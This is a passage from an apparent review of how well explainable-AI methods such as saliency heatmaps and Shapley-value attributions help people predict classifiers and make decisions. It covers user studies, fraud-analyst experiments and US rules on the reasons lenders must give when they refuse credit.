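- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Foxes.** A classifier trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would do so.

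For the animal tasks, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong on half the images. The score for an explanation method after K examples is

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

where accuracy is the share of the classifier's outputs that participants predict correctly. For huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three tests, against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without heatmaps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score summarises the curve through these points, and the published scores match the average of the three ratios, here 1.34.

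| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over no heatmap. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

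The gains on leaves look small partly because people already predicted the classifier with 75% accuracy on average without help, so even perfect predictions would have earned a Utility score of only about 1.33. The best methods raised average accuracy to about 85%, a useful improvement. No method helped with the foxes.

The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the worst for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradients suit thin structures such as veins, but break a large region such as a snowy background into many specks, which makes it hard to recognise. Grad-CAM's broad patches show large regions well and thin structures poorly. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none because the control heatmap lowered accuracy, but it did so on only two of the tasks.

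### Formal scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with the deletion score, a formal measure of how the model's output degrades as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, so the deletion score was a poor guide to how much a method taught people. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. Insertion scores and another formal measure, μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

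This is good evidence against using deletion scores alone to choose heatmaps for people, but weak evidence that faithfulness is harmful. The comparison covers only six methods on each task. Deletion scores also favour methods whose reference matches the one the tester uses to replace deleted pixels. For instance, if the tester paints deleted pixels black, Integrated Gradients with a black reference has an advantage unrelated to how well its heatmaps help people.

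In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that heatmap methods differ in sharpness and complexity as well as correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correctness. They therefore varied only correctness. They replaced photographs with wavy curves, about which people have no prior knowledge, and used a simulated AI that sorted the curves into two classes.

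Each curve contained one bump that determined its class, a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell enough to hide the bump. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve, and the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the true bump by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Two hundred people each saw heatmaps at one of these levels. They made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without, with the heatmaps shown throughout.

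| Overlap with the true bump | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness mattered, since people with correct heatmaps did much better than those with the two least correct kinds. But raising the overlap from 55% to 70% brought no detectable gain, so a developer could improve a formal score substantially without helping users. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a gap of that size between real methods may or may not matter to users.

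Even with a correct heatmap, many participants could not predict the classifier well. At 100% overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People's ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to guesses.

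The experiment has no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to inform them. It also measures correctness by overlap with a known answer, which isn't available for real classifiers. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation on photographs. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method depended on whether it was judged by formal measures, people's ratings or tests of their understanding.

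### Where, but not what

Neither deletion scores nor heatmap complexity explained why every method failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how well a heatmap compresses as an image file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but leaves showed no clear pattern, and the fox heatmaps were not unusually complex.

Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. For a husky on snow, location is nearly enough, because a viewer who sees colour on the snow can guess that the classifier relies on it. For a fox with colour on its ears, the viewer must still guess whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or shade. Kit foxes and red foxes both have ears, so the heatmap colours the same region for both labels.

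To test this, they cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They calculated similarity as 1 minus LPIPS, a computed measure of the visual difference between images that agrees well with human judgements. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. For huskies and wolves, Utility never rose as similarity increased across the six methods, and Grad-CAM had the least similar patches and the most useful heatmaps.

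On the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, slightly higher than any method's on the foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions. So there can be no fixed level of similarity above which heatmaps stop working. The fox task also differed in other ways. The classifier's mistakes there may have followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with better explanations. Similarity is a plausible cause of the failure, but nobody varied it while keeping the classifier and the images the same.

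The experiment with curves supports the general idea. Its heatmaps showed exactly where the bump was, but participants still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other, and many never did.

Several researchers have tried to supply the missing information. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method that tests how much a classifier relies on a concept people recognise. In one of its experiments, 50 crowd workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Later methods show a heatmap alongside similar patches from other images or a picture of what the network responded to. A review of such comparisons found that heatmaps with this extra information always helped more than heatmaps alone, though researchers often design these studies to show the advantages of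 a new method.

In a study in *ConEx* (2026), which ties heatmaps to concepts, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate explanations matched it best. They also said which candidates they could recognise and named them in a word or two. The study tests whether people can tell what a highlighted region represents, but not whether they can then predict the classifier, the task at which heatmaps failed on the foxes.

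### What the viewer expects

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a mathematical account of how a heatmap changes what a viewer expects a classifier to do. They suggest that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would. When people see its heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and they shift towards the label whose heatmap is more similar.

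The theory uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. For two possible labels, A and B, the probability that the viewer expects the AI to choose A is

P(A given the heatmap) = L(A) × P(A) / [ L(A) × P(A) + L(B) × P(B) ]

P(A) is the probability the viewer gave to A before seeing the heatmap. L(A) measures how well the heatmap fits that label:

L(A) = λ × exp( −λ × (1 − similarity) )

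The number λ sets how quickly the fit declines as the heatmaps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from work by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how people generalise from one thing to another. Similarity is computed pixel by pixel:

similarity = Σ eᵢ rᵢ / ( √Σ eᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ² )

Here eᵢ is the strength of the AI's heatmap at pixel i, and rᵢ is the strength of the viewer's own heatmap for the label. The result is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap.

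Suppose a photograph shows a husky on snow, and the AI must label it "husky" or "wolf". To keep the sums short, divide the picture into head, body and snow. The viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI will say "wolf". For "husky" the viewer would mark the head and body, (1, 1, 0), and for "wolf" the head and the snow, (1, 0, 1). With λ = 2, two possible heatmaps have these effects:

| AI's heatmap | Similarity to viewer's "husky" heatmap | Similarity to viewer's "wolf" heatmap | Viewer's probability of "wolf" |
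|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 51% |
| Head and body (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 8% |

Now suppose that the AI says "wolf" in both cases and both heatmaps are faithful. The heatmap on the snow moves the viewer towards the right prediction, but the one on the animal moves the viewer away from it, because that heatmap is what the viewer would have drawn for a husky. A formal measure could give both heatmaps the highest score, since it compares them only with the classifier and not with what the viewer would have drawn.

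The formula also fits the failure on the foxes. If a viewer would mark the same ears and muzzle for either species, any heatmap is equally similar to the two the viewer would draw, so seeing it does not change the prediction. This extends the theory, because the fox participants did not see heatmaps while making their predictions.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. The hypotheses and analyses were preregistered. For each photograph, participants predicted which of two labels the classifier had given, the true one or a plausible wrong one. Forty-one people did this without heatmaps, and their answers supplied the prior beliefs. Forty-six did it with heatmaps. Another 137 people drew the regions they considered important for one of the labels, and the average drawing served as the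 viewer's own heatmap.

Without heatmaps, people expected the classifier to be right on 73% of the photographs. The regression results give these rates of correct prediction:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap | Theory's prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

Heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them slightly less accurate at predicting it when it was right. Even with heatmaps, people predicted the mistakes less often than they would have by guessing at random between the two labels. The heatmap made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

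The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). That figure overstates the theory's success, because the predictions include prior beliefs measured on the same photographs. A better test is whether the heatmap part of the formula improves the predictions, and the full theory did predict the answers significantly better than prior beliefs alone. It also beat versions that added up the differences between pixels or let the fit decline for very similar heatmaps, though its advantage over the version with pixel differences was small.

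The drawings have weaknesses. People given the true label only had to enclose the object, while those given the wrong label had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had used. Yang and colleagues also relaxed their registered rule for excluding careless drawings, which would have removed most of the participants, though the results were much the same under the original rule. The theory needs new drawings for every photograph, so a developer can't yet use it as an easy substitute for a user study.

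If the theory is right, the similarity that plausibility scores reward also affects what viewers expect the classifier to predict. A heatmap that neatly covers the object would lead them to expect the correct label, whether or not the classifier gives it. Guided Backpropagation would have this effect even when applied to a network with random weights.

### Older classifiers and untrained viewers

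Both of these experiments on photographs used non-specialists and classifiers from 2016 or earlier, as does most research on heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps on images. At least 62% used laypeople, and most used networks of the ResNet, VGG or Inception families. Only 9% involved experts in the subject of the images, and barely half reported any statistical analysis.

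Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found harm in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one, so the groups overlap. Müller attributes much of this variation to the task. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in the classifier, as with the huskies and wolves. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and in one medical study they led physicians to find disease in normal images. The choice of heatmap method mattered less than one might expect, and even badly distorted heatmaps often did little harm to performance. Müller suspects that many studies used tasks in which knowing where to look didn't help, so the quality of the heatmap could not matter.

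Those findings match Yang and colleagues' account of when heatmaps help. Heatmaps helped with tasks about the AI mostly when the AI was wrong, and with tasks about the image when it was right, because a correct heatmap can direct a person to the relevant detail. A heatmap's usefulness therefore depends partly on how often the classifier makes mistakes and on what the viewer has to do, and a score computed from the classifier and the heatmap includes neither.

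Researchers now also make heatmaps for models that connect images with text, but recent studies with people have mostly measured something other than how well people can predict a model. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of seven artworks that they thought relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked the heatmaps from seven methods. This measures how well the heatmaps agree with human judgement. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Students can answer both questions without having learned to predict the classifier.

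*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to testing what people can infer. Its 200 participants, from 21 countries, saw heatmaps made from text prompts but did not see the prompts. Each photograph contained at least two different objects, and participants had to judge which one the heatmap referred to. They learned the right answer only after responding. Location is enough to solve this task when the objects are in different places, so success would not show that heatmaps can explain why a model confuses two kinds of fox.

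## Eight versions of Shapley values shown to fraud analysts

Shapley values allow a cleaner comparison than heatmap methods, which differ in several ways. A researcher can keep the formula and the display the same and change only the value function, which determines what it means for a feature to be absent. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this with eight versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They scored each version with formal measures, then showed the explanations to people who had to decide whether a case was risky.

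Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and the other two are at the University of Porto. Feedzai has an interest in explanations it can deploy. The researchers left out versions that need a causal model or a generative model of the data, because payment systems must respond within milliseconds. The results do not make explanations look good as a product feature, so commercial bias in their favor seems unlikely.

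### What stands in for an absent feature

Each version replaces the absent features with different values, and most versions average the model's output over many such replacements.

| Version | Values used for the absent features |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero for every feature |
| Mean baseline | The average of each feature |
| Uniform | Random values, with every value in a feature's range equally likely |
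| Marginal | The values of one randomly chosen past case |
| Joint-marginal | For each feature, the value from a separately chosen past case |
| Conditional | The values of past cases that resemble this one on the known features |
| Counterfactual | The values of an altered copy of the case that would get a different output |
| Filtered conditional | The values of past cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range |

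Suppose the software knows that a loan applicant is 19 and has to fill in their years with the current employer. The marginal version may copy 30 years from a past applicant, which is impossible for a 19-year-old. The conditional version would copy from other young applicants, but it can also give nonzero Shapley values to features that the model ignores, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's examples.

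Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, so the usual software uses shortcuts that differ between versions, and these may make two explanations differ. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of neural network to produce the attributions for every version. Each network learned to solve the weighted regression that defines Shapley values, using its own version's rule for absent features.

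They checked the networks against slow, careful estimates of the same values. The network for the zero baseline picked the same top feature as the estimates in 90% of cases, and most of the others did so in more than 80%. The rate was 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The control therefore worked less well for these two, which matters because they also had the largest effects on people's confidence.

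### The experiment

The cases came from five datasets: health risks in pregnancy, German loan applicants, home equity loans, personal income, and card payments from a real fraud-detection system. The datasets had between 6 and 54 features. For each one, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model (LightGBM).

Thirty-seven people made 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. Only five of the reviewers were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning well, but for four of the five datasets, no more than four reviewers said they knew the subject. The results therefore mostly show how technically educated people judge cases outside their own field.

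Reviewers saw the model's risk score, the details of the case and a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions. The chart came with short sentences generated from the attributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high". All versions used this format, and reviewers did not know which version they were seeing. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. Reviewers chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

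Some cases are harder than others, and reviewers get faster with practice. To separate these effects from that of the explanation, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between groups of observations, such as reviews by the same person. The regression included the Shapley version, the dataset, the type of model, the model's uncertainty and error, and the reviewer's experience.

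Most of the model's effects are odds ratios, the factors by which something multiplies the odds of an event. If reviewers gave a rating of "strong" half the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 61%. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Effects on accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, but effects on clarity are relative to the average explanation, because reviewers can't rate the clarity of an explanation they haven't seen.

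| Version | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
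| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

### Accuracy, confidence and clarity

No version reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The joint-marginal version had the highest odds ratio, 1.19, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, that range would correspond to between 76% and 87% with them. Model error mattered far more, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Reviewers tended to make mistakes on the cases the model got wrong, whatever explanation they saw.

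Confidence rose with every version, and rose clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Their figures are a warning sign, but they don't measure this bias, because an odds ratio averaged over all cases does not show whether reviewers became more confident in their wrong decisions or only in their right ones.

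Reviewers found the joint-marginal version the clearest, although its lead over the marginal version (1.52 against 1.18) could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations may be easier to follow when they describe only the model and ignore correlations in the data. But the zero baseline and the uniform version also ignore those correlations, and reviewers found both confusing.

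A more likely problem with the zero baseline is that zero is rarely a normal value. In a linear model, the mean baseline would give a borrower of exactly average age an attribution of zero for age, while the zero baseline could give age one of the longest bars in the chart. Reviewers were also about 16% slower on a typical case with the zero baseline.

### What "decoupled" means

Besides deletion and insertion, the researchers computed three other scores:

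- Sparsity is the sum of the sizes of the attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if a single feature gets everything and about 7.3 if 54 features share equally, so lower numbers mean sparser explanations.
- Sensitivity resembles Yeh and colleagues' measure, but divides the change in the attributions by the change in the output. Lower is better.
- Contrastivity is nearly the same ratio for a change that moves the case across the decision boundary. Here higher is better.

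The three versions that ranked first on at least one of the five scores were also the only three that reviewers found more confusing than average (a clarity odds ratio below 1). The zero baseline had the best deletion score, the uniform version the best sensitivity, and the filtered conditional version the best insertion score, sparsity and contrastivity. The filtered conditional version came last on sensitivity, as expected, because sensitivity penalizes the variation between explanations that contrastivity rewards.

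Eight versions are too few to establish a pattern. The deletion scores also varied so much between datasets and models that 0.11 is hard to distinguish from 0.15. Some of the zero baseline's lead may come from the values that replaced the deleted features, as can happen with heatmaps.

In their main test, the researchers checked whether each explanation's formal scores predicted the reviewer's ratings of clarity and confidence in individual reviews, after controlling for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's expertise. None of the scores was associated with higher ratings, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. This is what the researchers mean when they call formal scores "decoupled" from human judgement. The sparsity result is less surprising because the score covers all the features but the chart always had four bars, so a sparse explanation wasn't any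 shorter to read.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also describe the scores as decoupled from usefulness for decisions, which goes further than their test supports. Accuracy barely differed between versions, so there was hardly any difference for a score to predict. A deletion score might be a good guide to which explanations help people decide, but this experiment could not have detected that, nor could it show that clear explanations lead to better decisions. They advise designers to prefer the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but to be wary of the conditional version, as well as the counterfactual one, because both inflate confidence.

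### Confidence among professionals

The 2026 experiment included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about fraud analysts in particular. Two earlier experiments at the same company used only professionals, but just three of them. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues had the analysts review card payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment data alone and 51% when they also saw the model's score. With the data, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for tree models), they were right 57% to 60% of the time, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

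Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. As in the analysts' real work, about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. They measured how much revenue would be lost to wrong decisions, because letting a fraud through costs more than blocking an honest customer. They also added two controls, one with randomly chosen features as the explanation and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Each row of the table covers 500 payments.

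| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| … with SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| … with LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| … with random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| … with irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

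The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the explanations slowed them down without significantly changing accuracy or revenue. The analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, compared with 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the method with the greatest loss of revenue. SHAP's 27% was not significantly higher than the figure for the score alone. Despite their greater confidence, the analysts did not pass fewer payments to senior colleagues.

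Practice may have caused some of this rise, because the analysts worked with the score alone before they saw the explanations. But their confidence fell again when the random and irrelevant features appeared at the end, so practice is probably not the only cause. The analysts rated the nonsense explanations much lower than the sensible ones, so they could evidently tell them apart, but their decisions were about equally good with either. The experiment shows that this can happen among professionals, but three people are too few to show how often.

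### When people are told how faithful an explanation is

Participants in these experiments did not see the formal scores. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed participants one on screen in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. Their F-score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation, treated as a simple model, gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model. They explained the score to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, then showed them pictures with highlighted regions and asked whether they would recommend the model behind each one.

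The models were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlights themselves. Some highlights covered the region an expert would look at and others did not, and the F-score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). In one task, the models distinguished two lung conditions on chest X-rays, a subject that doctors know and students don't. The table shows how much each change raised trust, on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

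| Change to the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Right region instead of wrong one, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Right region instead of wrong one, low F-score | 1.11 | 0 |
| High F-score instead of low one, right region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High F-score instead of low one, wrong region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The doctors trusted models whose highlights matched their medical knowledge, even when, judging by the F-score, the explanation hardly represented the model. People with the relevant knowledge did the same in all three tasks, including two about butterflies in which the researchers taught participants what to look for. This is the strongest finding, and it fits the concern that people trust plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

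Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, the one for doctors who had not learned how to tell male butterflies from female ones. Its p-value of 0.0008 is significant at the correct threshold of about 0.0014, which is 0.05 divided by their 36 tests, but not at the 0.0001 they print as the result of that division. On the X-rays, the students' trust hardly responded to anything. When the highlighted region was right, the F-score affected the doctors' trust more than the students'.

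### Other studies of explanations and decisions

The small effects on accuracy at Feedzai are typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given an AI's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but 0.09 better than people given only the prediction. A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over the prediction alone shrank to 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Attributions did about as well as other types of explanation.

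The difference between 0.52 and 0.09 also helps in interpreting more favourable reviews. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnoses with explanations. Most of its evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. If doctors had no AI before, the improvement includes whatever the prediction alone contributed.

There are exceptions even under the stricter comparison. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations, a significant difference. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

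*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations helped in one task but not in another. In visual puzzles, 27 people solved 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In questions from a law school admission test, people who saw a language model's written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, against 48.5% for people who saw only its answer and 60% for the model itself. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large, and those who saw explanations also rejected more of the model's wrong answers in favour of the right one. The written explanations may have helped because readers could check them against the question, which an analyst can hardly do with four bars in a chart.

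Another possible reason is that people often learn nothing new from attributions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in these terms. Explanations helped people judge whether a text was deceptive, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people lacked. Amarasinghe and colleagues similarly suspect that their fraud model picks up the same signals as the analysts.

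Short experiments may also underestimate what explanations can do. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not capture learning over a longer period. It also covered only tables of data, so its results may not hold for text or images. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session and never learned whether they had been right. The reanalysis compared the performance of person and AI together with that of whichever did better alone. The pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when participants received explanations but no feedback, and better by 0.3 when they received both, although the margin of error for the second figure includes zero. None of the 74 studies tested the effect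 of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the few studies with feedback and the rest may account for the result.

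## Reasons given to people refused credit

The reviewers in Feedzai's experiments used explanations to decide other people's cases. Someone who has been refused a loan may need an explanation to correct an error in their file, improve their chances next time or contest the refusal. In the United States and the European Union, lenders often have a legal duty to explain a refusal accurately and understandably, so the same short text has to be faithful to the model and make sense to someone who has never seen it.

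### What US lenders must disclose

The US duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, as amended in 1976. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which either gives the "principal reasons" or says that the applicant can ask for them. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act, sets out the details. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum.

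Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes behind the duty to give reasons. Legislators expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less, which works only if the reasons are true, because a lender could otherwise give an innocent reason for a discriminatory refusal. Legislators also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their applications or correct mistakes, and for that applicants must understand the reasons.

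The official interpretation of the notice rules is the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. It is strict about accuracy and lenient about detail:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, instead of "too short a period of residence".
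- No particular number of reasons is necessary, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

These rules put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender who ticks a box on the standard form for a reason it didn't use does not comply, according to the copy of the regulation's appendix on CustomsMobile.

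The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an application passes the scoring system and a loan officer then refuses it, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. For the same reason, a lender can't simply copy the "key factors" that a credit bureau supplies with a credit score, since those explain the score and not the refusal.

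A notice is a rationale, because it names features without giving them numbers. It need not show the direction of an effect. An applicant can guess the direction from "length of residence", but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few. The limit of about four reasons is a judgement about readers, and the CFPB cites no evidence for it.

Recent changes have left these duties in place. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the agency withdrew both. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them. The agency cited a general policy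 against issuing guidance.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that changed Regulation B itself. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule's changes and mentions none to the notices, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements did not change. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

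### How a lender can choose the reasons

The CFPB accepts various ways of choosing reasons and describes two. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average, either for applicants who narrowly passed or for all applicants, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls.

Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, in which the lender adds up separate points for each factor. In the small credit model, a short history has no separate points because it adds 4 when utilisation is high and nothing otherwise, so a lender with a model like this needs a different rule.

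Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The bank later applied for a patent on the method. It has four steps:

1. Combine closely related features into groups, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose a reference, which is a profile that the lender would approve.
3. Take the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default and the reference's, and divide it among the groups by their Shapley values.
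4. Name the groups with the largest shares.

With two features, the division can be derived without any axioms by averaging each feature's effect when the other has the applicant's value and its effect when the other has the reference value. Only the first effect describes the applicant's actual file.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers, designed to resemble credit bureau records. A neural network estimated each applicant's probability of default from ten features, and they assumed the lender would refuse anyone above 25%. Their reference was a favourable profile with a 1.6% probability of default. The table shows how the method divided the difference in log-odds for two refused applicants.

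| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.93 (59%) | 1.79 (30%) |
| Recent inquiries | 1.17 (36%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 (76%) |
| Balances | 0.13 (4%) | −0.33 (−6%) |
| Utilisation | 0.02 (1%) | −0.02 (0%) |

A notice with two reasons would give the first applicant credit age and inquiries, and the second applicant late payments and credit age. Grouping the features changed the second applicant's reasons. When Nair and colleagues treated all ten features separately, the second applicant's two largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the total amount overdue (1.71). Both reasons in the notice would then have been about late payments, and credit age would have been left out.

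But a group can be too vague to act on. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for the group does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit. In Nair and colleagues' network, the risk did not rise steadily with average balance, so an applicant who saw "balances" on a notice might not know whether they owed too much or too little.

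A lender cannot get a group's share by adding up the shares of its individual features, which are what standard software would supply. For the second applicant, the separate shares of the late-payment features add up to 4.55, but their share as a group is 4.48. Credit age was not in any group, yet its share rose from 1.57 to 1.79 when the other features were combined.

Nair and colleagues also argue that lenders should restrict the model before they try to explain it. For example, more late payments should never lower the estimated risk, because a refusal based on such a pattern would have no reasonable explanation. They applied restrictions of this kind to six features of their network. On new data, the restricted network separated defaulters from other customers slightly better than an unrestricted one did (0.797 against 0.787, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

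### A notice for the small credit model

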